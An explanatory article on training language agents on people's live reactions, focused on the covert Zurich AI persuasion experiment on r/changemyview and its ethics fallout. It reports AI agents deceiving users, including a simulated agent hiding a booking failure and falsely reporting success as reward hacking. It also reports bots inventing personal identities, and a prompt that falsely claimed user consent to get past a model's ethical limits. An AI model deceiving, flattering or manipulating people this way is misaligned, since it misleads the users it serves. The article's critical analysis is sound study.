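# Training language agents on people's live reactions without their consent

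## What it means to train a language agent on people's reactions

A language agent is a program, built on a large language model, that writes messages or takes other actions without a person directing each step. Its developers can train it on people's reactions to what it writes. Suppose an agent posts comments in an online forum. Readers vote each comment up or down, and the developers' software stores the comments with their votes. After thousands of comments, the developers adjust the agent so that it is more likely to write comments resembling the popular ones, and the adjusted version continues posting. The readers have supplied training data by voting, but they may not know that the commenter was a machine or that their votes did more than change a comment's position on the page.

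Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, ran a loop of this kind on Instagram, with answers in the place of votes. Their agent posted questions under people's photographs, asking for instance what material a table was made of. A second program read the replies and marked a question as a success if it had drawn an answer and as a failure otherwise. Those marks trained a classifier to predict which questions people would answer, and the prediction became part of the reward for the agent's next questions. The whole reward was a weighted sum:

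$$R = \alpha R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{knowledge}}, \quad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The first term is the predicted chance of an answer. The second is larger when the agent's image-recognition model is less certain about the picture, so it favours questions whose answers the model could learn from. At α = 1, only the predicted chance of an answer would count.

Developers usually tune a model on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare responses under written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the chatbot company Chai Research, says that ranking tens of thousands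 of responses by hand is slow and expensive, whereas users leave reactions as they chat.

### What the signals record

An engagement signal is a recorded reaction to an agent's output, such as a vote, a reply, an emoji reaction, a longer conversation or a return visit. A reaction doesn't by itself show that the agent helped the person, and some signals are much better evidence of whether it did than others.

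Votes are the most familiar kind of reaction. On Reddit they feed into karma, a running score for each account. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, does not treat votes as direct measurements of preference, because the count also depends on how many people saw the question, how busy the platform was and when the answer appeared. It therefore compares answers only with other answers to the same question. This removes some of the distortion, but votes still reflect readers' tastes. Scott and Roberts (2026) warn in *KARMA* that Reddit votes may favour emotionally striking content over accurate content.

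The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, has a more specific signal. Members award a delta (Δ) to a comment that changes their view. A delta is good evidence of persuasion but much weaker evidence that the new view is better founded than the old one.

Inside a chatbot, people can tap a thumbs-up or a heart. Han and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the absence of one means very little. People also tend to use hearts to close a conversation warmly, so a friendly goodbye can get the heart for a useful answer three messages earlier. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, even though the question may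 have made the answer possible.

Continued conversation is far more plentiful. Nie and colleagues count a reply within ten minutes. Irvine and colleagues label a response as engaging if the user sends at least K further messages after it, so K = 1 counts any reply. But a user may reply because they are enjoying the exchange or because they are still trying to get a usable answer, and a user who got what they needed and closed the app counts as a failure. A request to regenerate a response is easier to interpret, since it usually means the user was disappointed with the first attempt.

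Retention is the share of users who return a given number of days after their first conversation, such as 30. It is often what companies care about most. It is hard to interpret because it isn't tied to any particular response, and people may return out of habit or dependence as well as because they find the agent useful.

Coding tools can collect perhaps the most direct signal of whether an agent really helped. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company Cursor tracks whether its agent's edits stay in the user's project and whether the user expresses dissatisfaction in the next message. Code that stays has at least survived some use, but code with a fault that surfaces months later would still have counted as a success.

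### How a signal changes an agent

Developers want to change the agent's policy, its learned rule for producing a response in a given context. In the simplest method, they collect responses together with their signals, discard all but the best responses, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the ones they kept. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that similar responses become more probable. The model learns nothing directly from the discarded responses.

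Reinforcement learning usually takes two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people will react. Its training data consist of conversations $x$, responses $y$ and a label $s$, which is 1 if the signal occurred (a heart, say) and 0 if it did not. The reward model outputs a probability $p$, and training reduces the loss

$$-[\,s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,],$$

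which is small when the prediction matches what the person did. In the second stage the agent writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version, so that the quantity to maximise is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

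Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the outputs of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. No person reacts to the agent's responses during this second stage. The training pushes the agent towards *predicted* approval, and the prediction may be badly wrong for kinds of response that no user has seen.

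In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N candidate responses to each user message, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so the developers can restore the old agent by switching the reward model off. The effect on the user can still be much like that of training, because the user never sees the other candidates.

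Finally, developers can use A/B tests to choose between whole versions of an agent. They randomly assign users to version A or version B, compare how the two groups behave, and keep the version with the better results. They don't need to score individual responses. A company that runs these tests repeatedly and always keeps the winner has built a slow training loop, even if no reaction ever enters a training set. Developers can also combine the methods. Nie and colleagues use fine-tuning on high-scoring responses, reinforcement learning and A/B tests in a single development cycle.

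### Live and archived signals

A live signal is a reaction that people give to the agent's own output while it is in use, and that developers feed back into choosing or changing the agent. An archived signal is a reaction that people gave earlier, usually to other people's posts, and that developers later use for training. A live signal stays live even if training is delayed. If a company trains on the hearts its chatbot received a month ago, they are still live signals because they were reactions to that chatbot.

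With archived signals, the people who reacted never met the agent, and the agent can't change their reactions. KARMA uses archived signals in the form of old Reddit votes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses platform logs, starting from 2.5 million users, to train a simulator that predicts a user's next reaction, including written comments. With live signals, the agent acts on the people whose reactions will shape its next version. Cursor, for example, ships a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues.

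Covert persuasion is separate from both, because an experimenter can deploy a disguised agent and count the reactions without training on them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the abstract in which University of Zurich researchers describe their covert experiment on r/changemyview, treats deltas as an outcome to measure and mentions no retraining on them. One of the experiment's three conditions did use a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, but those comments were archived and predated the experiment. The forum's moderators also cared about the distinction between archived and live reactions. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, they considered an earlier OpenAI experiment acceptable, and that experiment had used an offline archive of the forum.

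### Persuasion, sycophancy, manipulation and reward hacking

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which relies on deception, concealment or exploiting a weakness instead of on reasons the person could assess. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a person in a way that sacrifices accuracy or that person's interests. Reward hacking is raising the measured score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure.

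Suppose a person asks an agent to book a flight to New York. If the agent points out that Tuesday's flight costs half as much and the person changes the date, the agent has persuaded them with a reason they can check. If the person proposes a connection that is far too short and the agent praises the plan, that is sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to construct a situation in which the booking tool returns an error that the person cannot see. An agent that hides the error and asks whether the person really wants to travel in such weather is manipulating them, even if the weather is bad, because the question serves to steer them away from discovering the failure. An agent that reports a successful booking is deceiving them outright. If the person responds with a thumbs-up,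 the false report is also reward hacking, because it raised the agent's score without getting the person a seat.

The terms overlap, but reward hacking need not mislead any user. It means raising a score without serving the score's purpose, and Jackson and colleagues give the example of splitting code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) describes a question-asking agent for social media with nine "social strategies", which include complimenting the picture and the poster's expertise. A compliment on a picture can be deserved, but an agent that gives one regardless of the picture, because compliments draw answers, has become sycophantic.

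None of this requires the agent to intend anything. It is enough that training has made the flattering or deceptive response more probable.

### What consent can mean

People who complain that a company or a research team acted "without consent" may have any of four things in mind.

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study, given before it begins and after the researchers have explained its nature and risks. Debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why, cannot replace consent because it comes too late for anyone to decline. Facebook's emotional contagion experiment is the standard example of research without informed consent. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* describes how the experimenters manipulated the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without their knowledge or consent.

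When people accept a platform's terms of service, they agree to general conditions that may let the company share or reuse what they post. Not everyone knows what they have accepted. In a pilot survey of 255 people cited in *Who Tweets?*, 73% knew that accepting the terms gave third parties access to some of their information. *Who Tweets?* also argues that researchers who work with Twitter posts in bulk cannot in practice ask every user for informed consent, which is a large part of why research on archives relies on the terms.

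A forum's moderators can permit a bot under the forum's rules, but they probably cannot agree to a study on each member's behalf. Ho (2025) reports that r/changemyview does not allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots, and that the researchers informed its moderators of the Zurich experiment only as a "disclosure step".

Knowing that one is talking to a machine involves no agreement at all, though people often run it together with consent.

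Each of these can be present without the others. A laboratory volunteer may sign up for a study in which the partner is either a person or a program, and never learn which it was. Facebook's users had accepted the site's terms, and the experimenters did not ask for any further agreement. On a self-run forum with no terms of service, the moderators could let in a disguised bot without telling the members. A traveller who uses a labelled chatbot at a station kiosk knows that it is a machine but has not agreed to anything.

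Researchers can disclose some of what they are doing without getting consent first. Krishna and colleagues opened every Instagram question with "We are a computer science research project." After 48 hours they sent a direct message explaining that the answers would improve an AI agent and offering to leave out the person's response. Stanford University's ethics board had approved the procedure. But nobody on Instagram had agreed beforehand, and someone reading the opening line could easily have thought a student had typed the question.

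For the commercial products, the table below lists only what users could tell from the product itself. Users may realize they are talking to a chatbot without knowing that a heart reaction will help train the next version.

| Case | Signal | What the people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, questions on Instagram | Live: whether people answered | That a research project was asking; the purpose came in the debriefing |
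| *Can AI Change Your View?*, r/changemyview | Archived, in one condition: comments that had won deltas. New deltas measured, with no retraining described | Nothing during the experiment |
| Scott and Roberts, KARMA | Archived: Reddit votes | Nothing of this later use; they were voting in ordinary discussions |
| Irvine and colleagues, Chai | Live: continued chat, regenerated responses, star ratings | That they were using a chatbot |
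| Han and colleagues, Meta AI | Live: hearts | That they were using a chatbot |
| Nie and colleagues, Meta's AI characters | Live: replies, thumbs-up | That they were talking to an AI character |
| Jackson and colleagues, Cursor | Live: edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups | That they were using a coding agent |
| Williams and colleagues, simulated users | Neither: language models supplied the feedback | No people took part |

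## The covert persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview from accounts that looked like ordinary members', and counted how often the comments changed somebody's mind. They never published a full paper. The public evidence is their extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?*, passages critics copied from the team's preregistered plan, the team's statements on Reddit, and the comments themselves. The method is fairly clear from these sources, but the headline result, that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people, is much less certain.

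### What earns a delta

In an example from the abstract, a thread opens with the opinion that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. Direct replies to the post ("root-level" comments) must challenge or question some part of the view, while replies further down may also agree.

The original poster can award a delta after reconsidering or modifying their opinion, even if they don't abandon it. In the teacher thread, the poster gives one delta to a comment about resentment between departments and thanks the commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another delta comes several replies into a different exchange, for the suggestion that schools pay all teachers more.

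Users award deltas to particular comments that changed their view, so researchers have long used the forum's archive to study persuasion. *I understand your perspective* (2026) draws on a public corpus of 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments, all written before a language model could have produced them. The Zurich team wanted a live test instead. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they argued that volunteers who have agreed to an experiment behave differently from people who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them.

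### From a new post to a reply

The team's software handled each new post in six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models in use.
2. A randomiser assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions (generic, personalised or community-aligned), balancing them by topic and readability.
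3. In the personalised condition only, a "profiler" model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system generated 16 candidate replies. In the generic and personalised conditions they came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition they all came from a GPT-4o model that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
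5. Another language model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament, so the eventual winner had to beat four others in a row.
6. The winning reply went up after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

A researcher also reviewed every comment, but accounts differ on when. The registered plan, quoted in the political scientist Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed review "before or shortly after" publication, so a harmful comment could have reached its reader before anyone on the team had checked it. Reviewers would delete a comment if it was ethically problematic or openly mentioned that an AI had written it. After the experiment, the researchers told Reddit users that a human had reviewed and posted each comment, and they objected to the word "bots" for that reason, the news site 404 Media reports.

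### Invented people and a false statement about consent

The plan also contained a prompt for the models that wrote the replies. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by Willison, reproduces part of it. The prompt prohibited deception and lying about facts and real events, but the model was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". It is hard to see how a model could follow both instructions on a forum where readers take "I" to mean a person. One account, arguing about immigration, invented a Hispanic wife and her relatives, and included the year her father received amnesty.

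Other accounts claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also lists accounts posing as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

These lapses were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which moderators had released. The model labeled 42.9% as adopting a first-person identity, 64.7% as appealing to personal experience, and only 3.9% as claiming formal training or professional expertise. These percentages are approximate, although Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

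The Decoder suggests that the invented identities belonged to the personalised condition. Outsiders can't check this directly because the released comments aren't labelled by condition, but it is unlikely. If random assignment gave each condition about a third of the posts, the personalised one was too small to contain all of the 42.9% of comments with invented identities.

The best-known line in the plan comes from the profiler's prompt, which stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". No user had consented. Munger reads this, probably correctly, as a lie meant to get around the model's ethical guidelines, since a model might otherwise refuse to infer a stranger's ethnicity and politics. Some later accounts apply the line more widely. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert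 and Adams, 2025) describes it as a prompt to all three commercial and open models, but Munger identifies it as part of the profiler's instructions.

### The results, and why the totals disagree

The abstract covers comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478 (45%). They then calculated the share of comments that received a delta.

| Condition | Who wrote the comments | Delta rate | 95% confidence interval |
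|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Three models, given the poster's inferred attributes | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Generic | The same three models, given only the post | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Community-aligned | GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments with deltas | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Human baseline | Members of the forum | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

The abstract doesn't give the size of each condition, but the widths of the intervals are consistent with about 160 posts in each. If so, the three conditions earned roughly 29, 27 and 14 deltas. Profiling people, the most intrusive step in the pipeline, would then have added about two deltas, a difference indistinguishable from chance. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors ran three experiments with 76,977 participants and likewise found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted a model.

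Other reported totals are larger. On Reddit, the researchers reported 1,783 comments, which had earned 137 deltas and more than 20,000 upvotes. The moderators' figure of about 1,700 comments appears to be the same count, rounded. Jaidka and Ahmed's 1,532 comments come from an archive that covers 33 accounts and 1,515 threads.

That archive helps to explain why 1,783 is so much larger than 1,061. It contains almost exactly one comment per thread, so follow-up replies can't account for much of the difference. The accounts must have commented on several hundred threads that the abstract doesn't count. Some were probably later threads, because the abstract describes the experiment as still under way. Some may have involved hidden accounts. Ho reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, which made their posts invisible to everyone else, and the archive must include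 most of those because it covers 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed also list five subreddits, so a few of the comments may not have been on r/changemyview. None of this explains why the archive has about 250 fewer comments than the researchers' total.

The popularity figures are easier to reconcile. The abstract reports more than 10,000 comment karma, and the later statement reports more than 20,000 upvotes. Downvotes reduce karma but not the upvote count, and the later figure probably covers more comments.

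The 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. That is less than half the abstract's rates for the personalised and generic conditions and slightly below its rate for the community-aligned one. If about 70 of the deltas fell within the 478 analysed posts, the other 1,305 comments earned about 67, a rate of 5%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which posts are analysed.

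### Did training on deltas make the model worse?

The community-aligned condition is the only part of the experiment in which people's reactions shaped a model. The researchers said they fine-tuned that model to match the community's writing style and unwritten norms. It did about half as well as the generic condition, which had no such training.

The two conditions differed in more than the training, so the results don't show that deltas are a bad training signal. In the generic condition, the judge chose among drafts from three models. If Claude wrote the best draft for most posts, the generic condition would have beaten any condition that relied on GPT-4o alone, tuned or not. To isolate the effect of tuning, the team would have needed a fourth condition in which untuned GPT-4o wrote all 16 drafts.

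The size of the gap is uncertain too. With 160 posts in each condition, a difference of 8 percentage points has a 95% interval from about half a point to 15 points.

Still, this kind of tuning might have hurt for several reasons. A model fine-tuned only on comments that won deltas gets no examples of comments that failed. If both kinds tend to be short and hastily written, the model learns to write that way too, even though those traits don't explain why some comments won. The training also treats each comment as the sole cause of its delta, even when the poster was already wavering or an earlier reply had done most of the persuading. And a model trained to imitate one community may produce 16 similar drafts, which leaves the judge with less to choose from. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

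A developer who wanted an agent to persuade people, rather than just sound like a member of the community, could use the same archive differently. For example, they could train a reward model on successful and unsuccessful comments under the same post, then use its predictions to train the agent. Hackenburg and Tappin found that post-training (further training of a model that can already produce fluent text) increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, which suggests that better methods can work. So we can't infer much from the weak community-aligned result about how persuasive a determined developer could make an agent.

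The experiment also affects future archives of the forum, because some of that winter's deltas went to AI-written comments with invented life stories. Unless developers remove these comments, new models will learn from them as examples of how people persuade each other.

### "Three to six times" human performance

The multiple comes from dividing the rate for each of the three conditions by the human baseline, which was 0.027 before rounding. The ratios range from 3.3 to 6.7, but they may not measure an advantage in persuasion.

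Munger's main statistical objection is that the researchers dropped deleted posts, which made up more than half of the total. Dropping cases because of something that happened after the treatment can bias a result. For example, a poster who gets bored after an hour and deletes the thread was never going to award a delta, so removing that thread raises the success rate of the remaining comments. It is unclear from the abstract whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts.

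A rough calculation suggests that this couldn't account for the entire effect by itself, though Munger thinks it could. If none of the 583 discarded posts had produced a delta, the models would have earned about 70 deltas on 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, which is still nearly two and a half times the human rate. The rate for all 1,783 comments, 7.7%, is also well above the human rate. But before this adjustment, the models' average rate across the three conditions was over five times the human rate, so as much as half of that multiple could be an artefact of which posts survived.

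The human baseline raises more difficulties. The researchers did take some care over it. They counted only root-level comments, which have to challenge the poster's view, and they credited a person's comment with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the replies beneath it. That second choice favours the humans. They also compared the models with individual members who had made at least 30 comments in the preceding year. The personalised condition ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th percentile of "experts" who had previously earned at least 30 deltas. The community-aligned condition ranked in the 88th and 75th. So the models weren't just beating people who had wandered in once and left a throwaway remark. (The abstract goes on to connect these percentiles with thresholds for existential risk from AI, which is far more than a count of deltas can support.)

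But the baseline pools comments from the whole community, which probably pushes the human rate down. Suppose one post attracts 100 comments, two of which earn deltas, and another attracts five, one of which earns a delta. The pooled rate is three out of 105, or about 3%. A typical commenter who replied once to each post would have a 2% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second, an average of 11%. The models' comments were spread almost evenly, at about one per thread, so averaging across posts gives a fairer comparison. Nothing in the abstract indicates that the team did this.

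The first step of the pipeline, which removed posts about recent events, may also have helped the models. The experiment began during a US election season, and the moderator Logan MacGregor told the podcast Community Signal that many people were posting about one candidate or another. If those posters were unusually hard to persuade and the human baseline included them, the human commenters had a harder task than the models.

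The models were allowed to invent a bereavement, a career or a marriage to suit the argument. Willison points out that the experiment may have shown only that debaters who fabricate personal stories beat those who tell the truth about themselves, whether a person or a model writes the comments. This is perhaps the most damaging objection to a claim about AI in particular, and the team could have tested it by including a condition in which the models had no personas. Jaidka and Ahmed studied how the comments were worded, not which ones succeeded, so it remains unknown whether the invented identities won the deltas.

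The models' comments also involved more work than most people put into a reply. The median comment in the released archive was 226 words long, and the judge picked each comment as the best of 16 drafts. Munger objects that few members would put in that much effort. The objection matters for testing whether language models argue better than people, because that test should compare them with people who spend similar time on a reply. It matters less to somebody worried about a forum filling up with persuasive bots, because part of the worry is that bots can keep up that effort indefinitely.

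Early comments may get more of a poster's attention, and the models' comments usually arrived quickly. The researchers report that their findings held after they controlled for the time between a post and each comment, and that the results were consistent across topics and levels of readability, but they give no figures for these checks. They do not address the discarded posts, the fabricated experience or the extra drafts. Alpert and Adams add that the posters awarding deltas might themselves have been bots. That is possible on Reddit, but Alpert and Adams do not estimate how many were.

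A controlled experiment suggests what a better-matched comparison might show. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* randomly assigned 900 people to short debates against either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more strongly afterwards were 81% higher than in the comparison debates, with an interval from 26% to 161%. The personalised comments on Reddit had nearly eight times the human odds of earning a delta. The two outcomes are too different for the exact ratio to be reliable, but it seems that the models have a real advantage and that the Reddit comparison overstates it several times over.

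A poster who awarded a delta may have reversed their opinion completely or only qualified it slightly. The award is also public, and it comes from someone who came to the forum asking for counterarguments. The team measured nothing afterwards, so nobody knows whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later.

### What the experiment optimised

In the community-aligned condition, deltas from earlier discussions determined which examples the model learned from. In all three conditions, another language model chose which of 16 drafts to post. This is best-of-N selection, but the choice was based on that model's judgement instead of a score from a model trained on human reactions.

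Neither the abstract nor the passages that Munger and Willison quote from the registered plan mention retraining on the deltas that the experiment's own comments received. Jaidka and Ahmed's later description of the pipeline doesn't mention it either. In practical terms, the experiment still came close to live training, because the researchers had a record of which comments had earned deltas, and another round of fine-tuning on those comments would have trained the model on users' reactions to its own output.

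It is less clear how well the accounts were hidden. According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. But Reddit's automated filters had caught 21 of the 34 accounts, and the lack of complaints doesn't show that nobody noticed the rest. MacGregor recalls identifying one of the remaining accounts as a bot before becoming a moderator. MacGregor suspected a foreign government's disinformation campaign and didn't report it.

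No other covert experiment of this kind on a forum appears to be documented. The closest cases in the coverage are an earlier OpenAI test and Meta's bots in Facebook groups. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch) reports that OpenAI used only a downloaded copy of the forum. Meta's bots claimed to have children, but Willison notes that their posts carried a Meta AI label. The lack of other documented cases is weak evidence that the Zurich experiment was unique, because the journalist Tom Bartlett, interviewed by NPR (2025), doubted that anyone would have known about it if the researchers had not revealed it.

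## How the ethics committee, the university and Reddit responded

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the plan a year before the researchers' disclosure made the experiment public. The committee advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. They ran the experiment without following them, and the committee had no power to stop them.

### What the committee reviewed

In April 2024 a Zurich researcher asked the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that only the Reddit study involved AI bots. The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply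 fully with the platform's rules, according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

It is unclear whether this amounted to approval. Ho reports that, according to the researchers, the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. The university told journalists that the committee only makes recommendations. The committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion. The researchers broke the platform's rules with their first undisclosed AI comment, which also breached the committee's opinion if following those rules was a condition. If it was only a suggestion, the committee let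 a covert study go ahead while recommending that the researchers obey rules that prohibited it.

The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) say that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it.

The committee's procedures made such a switch easy. Researchers can submit a group application for several related studies before they have settled the details. They "should" ask for another review if a later change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the faculty's ethics checklist. The Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), apparently an earlier version of that checklist, has questions about taking part unknowingly and about deception. For a covert bot study, the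 answer to both was "yes" from the start. Another question covers asking participants for sensitive information, but none covers inferring it from their old posts. So the researchers could perhaps start guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics without changing any answer on the form.

### From disclosure to bans

In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators. They admitted that the comments had broken the forum's rules and apologised, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking them. The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before any study in which they interact with users.

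The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, which a university spokeswoman later confirmed to Retraction Watch. The chair also promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. But the committee had no legal authority to block publication, and it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project offered "important insights" and the risks were "minimal". The committee had reviewed the study itself, so it was poorly placed to conclude that it had underestimated the risks.

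The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April, when the university was still defending publication. On 28 April Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers. By 30 April the university was saying that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. The researchers later sent what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

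A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts, which fits that claim, but the other 13 were still active when the moderators published their names.

The moderators had argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. They got at least part of the deterrent they wanted when the team gave up a journal article. The results still circulate, and Retraction Watch links to its own copy of the abstract because the original is no longer public.

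### What had changed by late 2026

Over time, the university described a smaller role for itself. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. It argued that the researchers were therefore responsible. If the lead researcher is also the principal investigator who was warned, the warning went to a former employee and may have had little practical effect.

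The same uncertainty delayed Dominika Blonski, the canton's data protection commissioner. She was concerned about the profiling of users but didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals, and had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo asked. None of the headings in her office's annual report, the Datenschutzbeauftragte des Kantons Zürich's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, is about Reddit. No findings from the university's internal investigation are publicly known. Nor is any lawsuit or settlement following Reddit's demands, though lawyers often settle such disputes privately.

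The faculty's ethics checklist, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), now includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. According to its notes, researchers will often need to work with the community's representatives. The 2022 form has no such question, but it is unclear whether the committee added it because of the Reddit experiment.

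In other respects the rules are no stricter. Researchers may still depart from a platform's rules if they weigh and justify the ethical implications. A "yes" on the 2026 checklist makes an application to the committee "recommended", whereas the 2022 version required one. The committee's current guidance, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still allows group applications. A team planning the same experiment today would have to consider the forum's rules, but it could still argue, as the Zurich team did, that the topic was important enough to break them.

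Reddit said it would do more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

### When researchers may deceive people

Some ethicists would not allow covert experiments at all. Peter Kirchschlaeger insists that researchers inform people "comprehensively and clearly in advance", according to a University of Lucerne notice (*Tagesanzeiger*, 2025). Most codes of research ethics are more permissive, because some questions in psychology can't be studied if participants know what the researchers are looking for.

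The US Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants, didn't govern this study, but it sets out the usual tests clearly. An ethics board may waive informed consent only if:

1. the study involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks people meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
2. the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they use any;
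4. the waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare;
5. the participants receive relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, stresses that the board decides whether the risk is minimal, and not just the researcher.

The Zurich committee's rules adopt a different American standard, the ethics code of the American Psychological Association. That code permits deception only if the study has significant prospective value and there is no feasible, effective alternative. Researchers must also explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

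Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, describes similar tests in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* and adds that researchers who work inside a community also need the consent of whoever has authority there. She compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers would obviously seek before studying its pupils.

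### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that going ahead without consent was justified because asking would have spoiled the study, the risk was low, the knowledge was important, and bad actors do this anyway.

The team justified not seeking consent by arguing that people respond differently to persuasion when they know they are in an experiment. *Can AI Change Your View?* adds that many earlier studies paid their participants. But people who post on r/changemyview already expect others to try to persuade them, because they go there to invite it. They didn't know that a program was doing the persuading, sometimes with an invented life story.

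The researchers could reply that this knowledge would have changed the results, and they are probably right. Someone who suspects that a commenter is a machine will presumably give less weight to its story of an abusive childhood, so labelling every comment would have defeated the purpose. But this doesn't explain why they asked nobody for permission. The moderators could have approved the study without any poster learning which comments came from a model. The moderators have since said they would have declined, but an expected refusal does not make asking "impracticable". If it did, researchers could claim a waiver whenever they expected people to say no.

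The claim of low risk had more support, since the ethics committee agreed with it. The posters had asked for counterarguments, a researcher reviewed the comments, and the accounts posted only 10 to 15 times a day, about 0.2% of the forum's average of 7,000 daily posts. However, that percentage understates the experiment's reach, because the comments appeared in more than 1,500 threads and probably reached many hundreds of posters and an unknown number of other readers.

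Human review was also a weak safeguard. One account accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people. Another argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, The Decoder reports.

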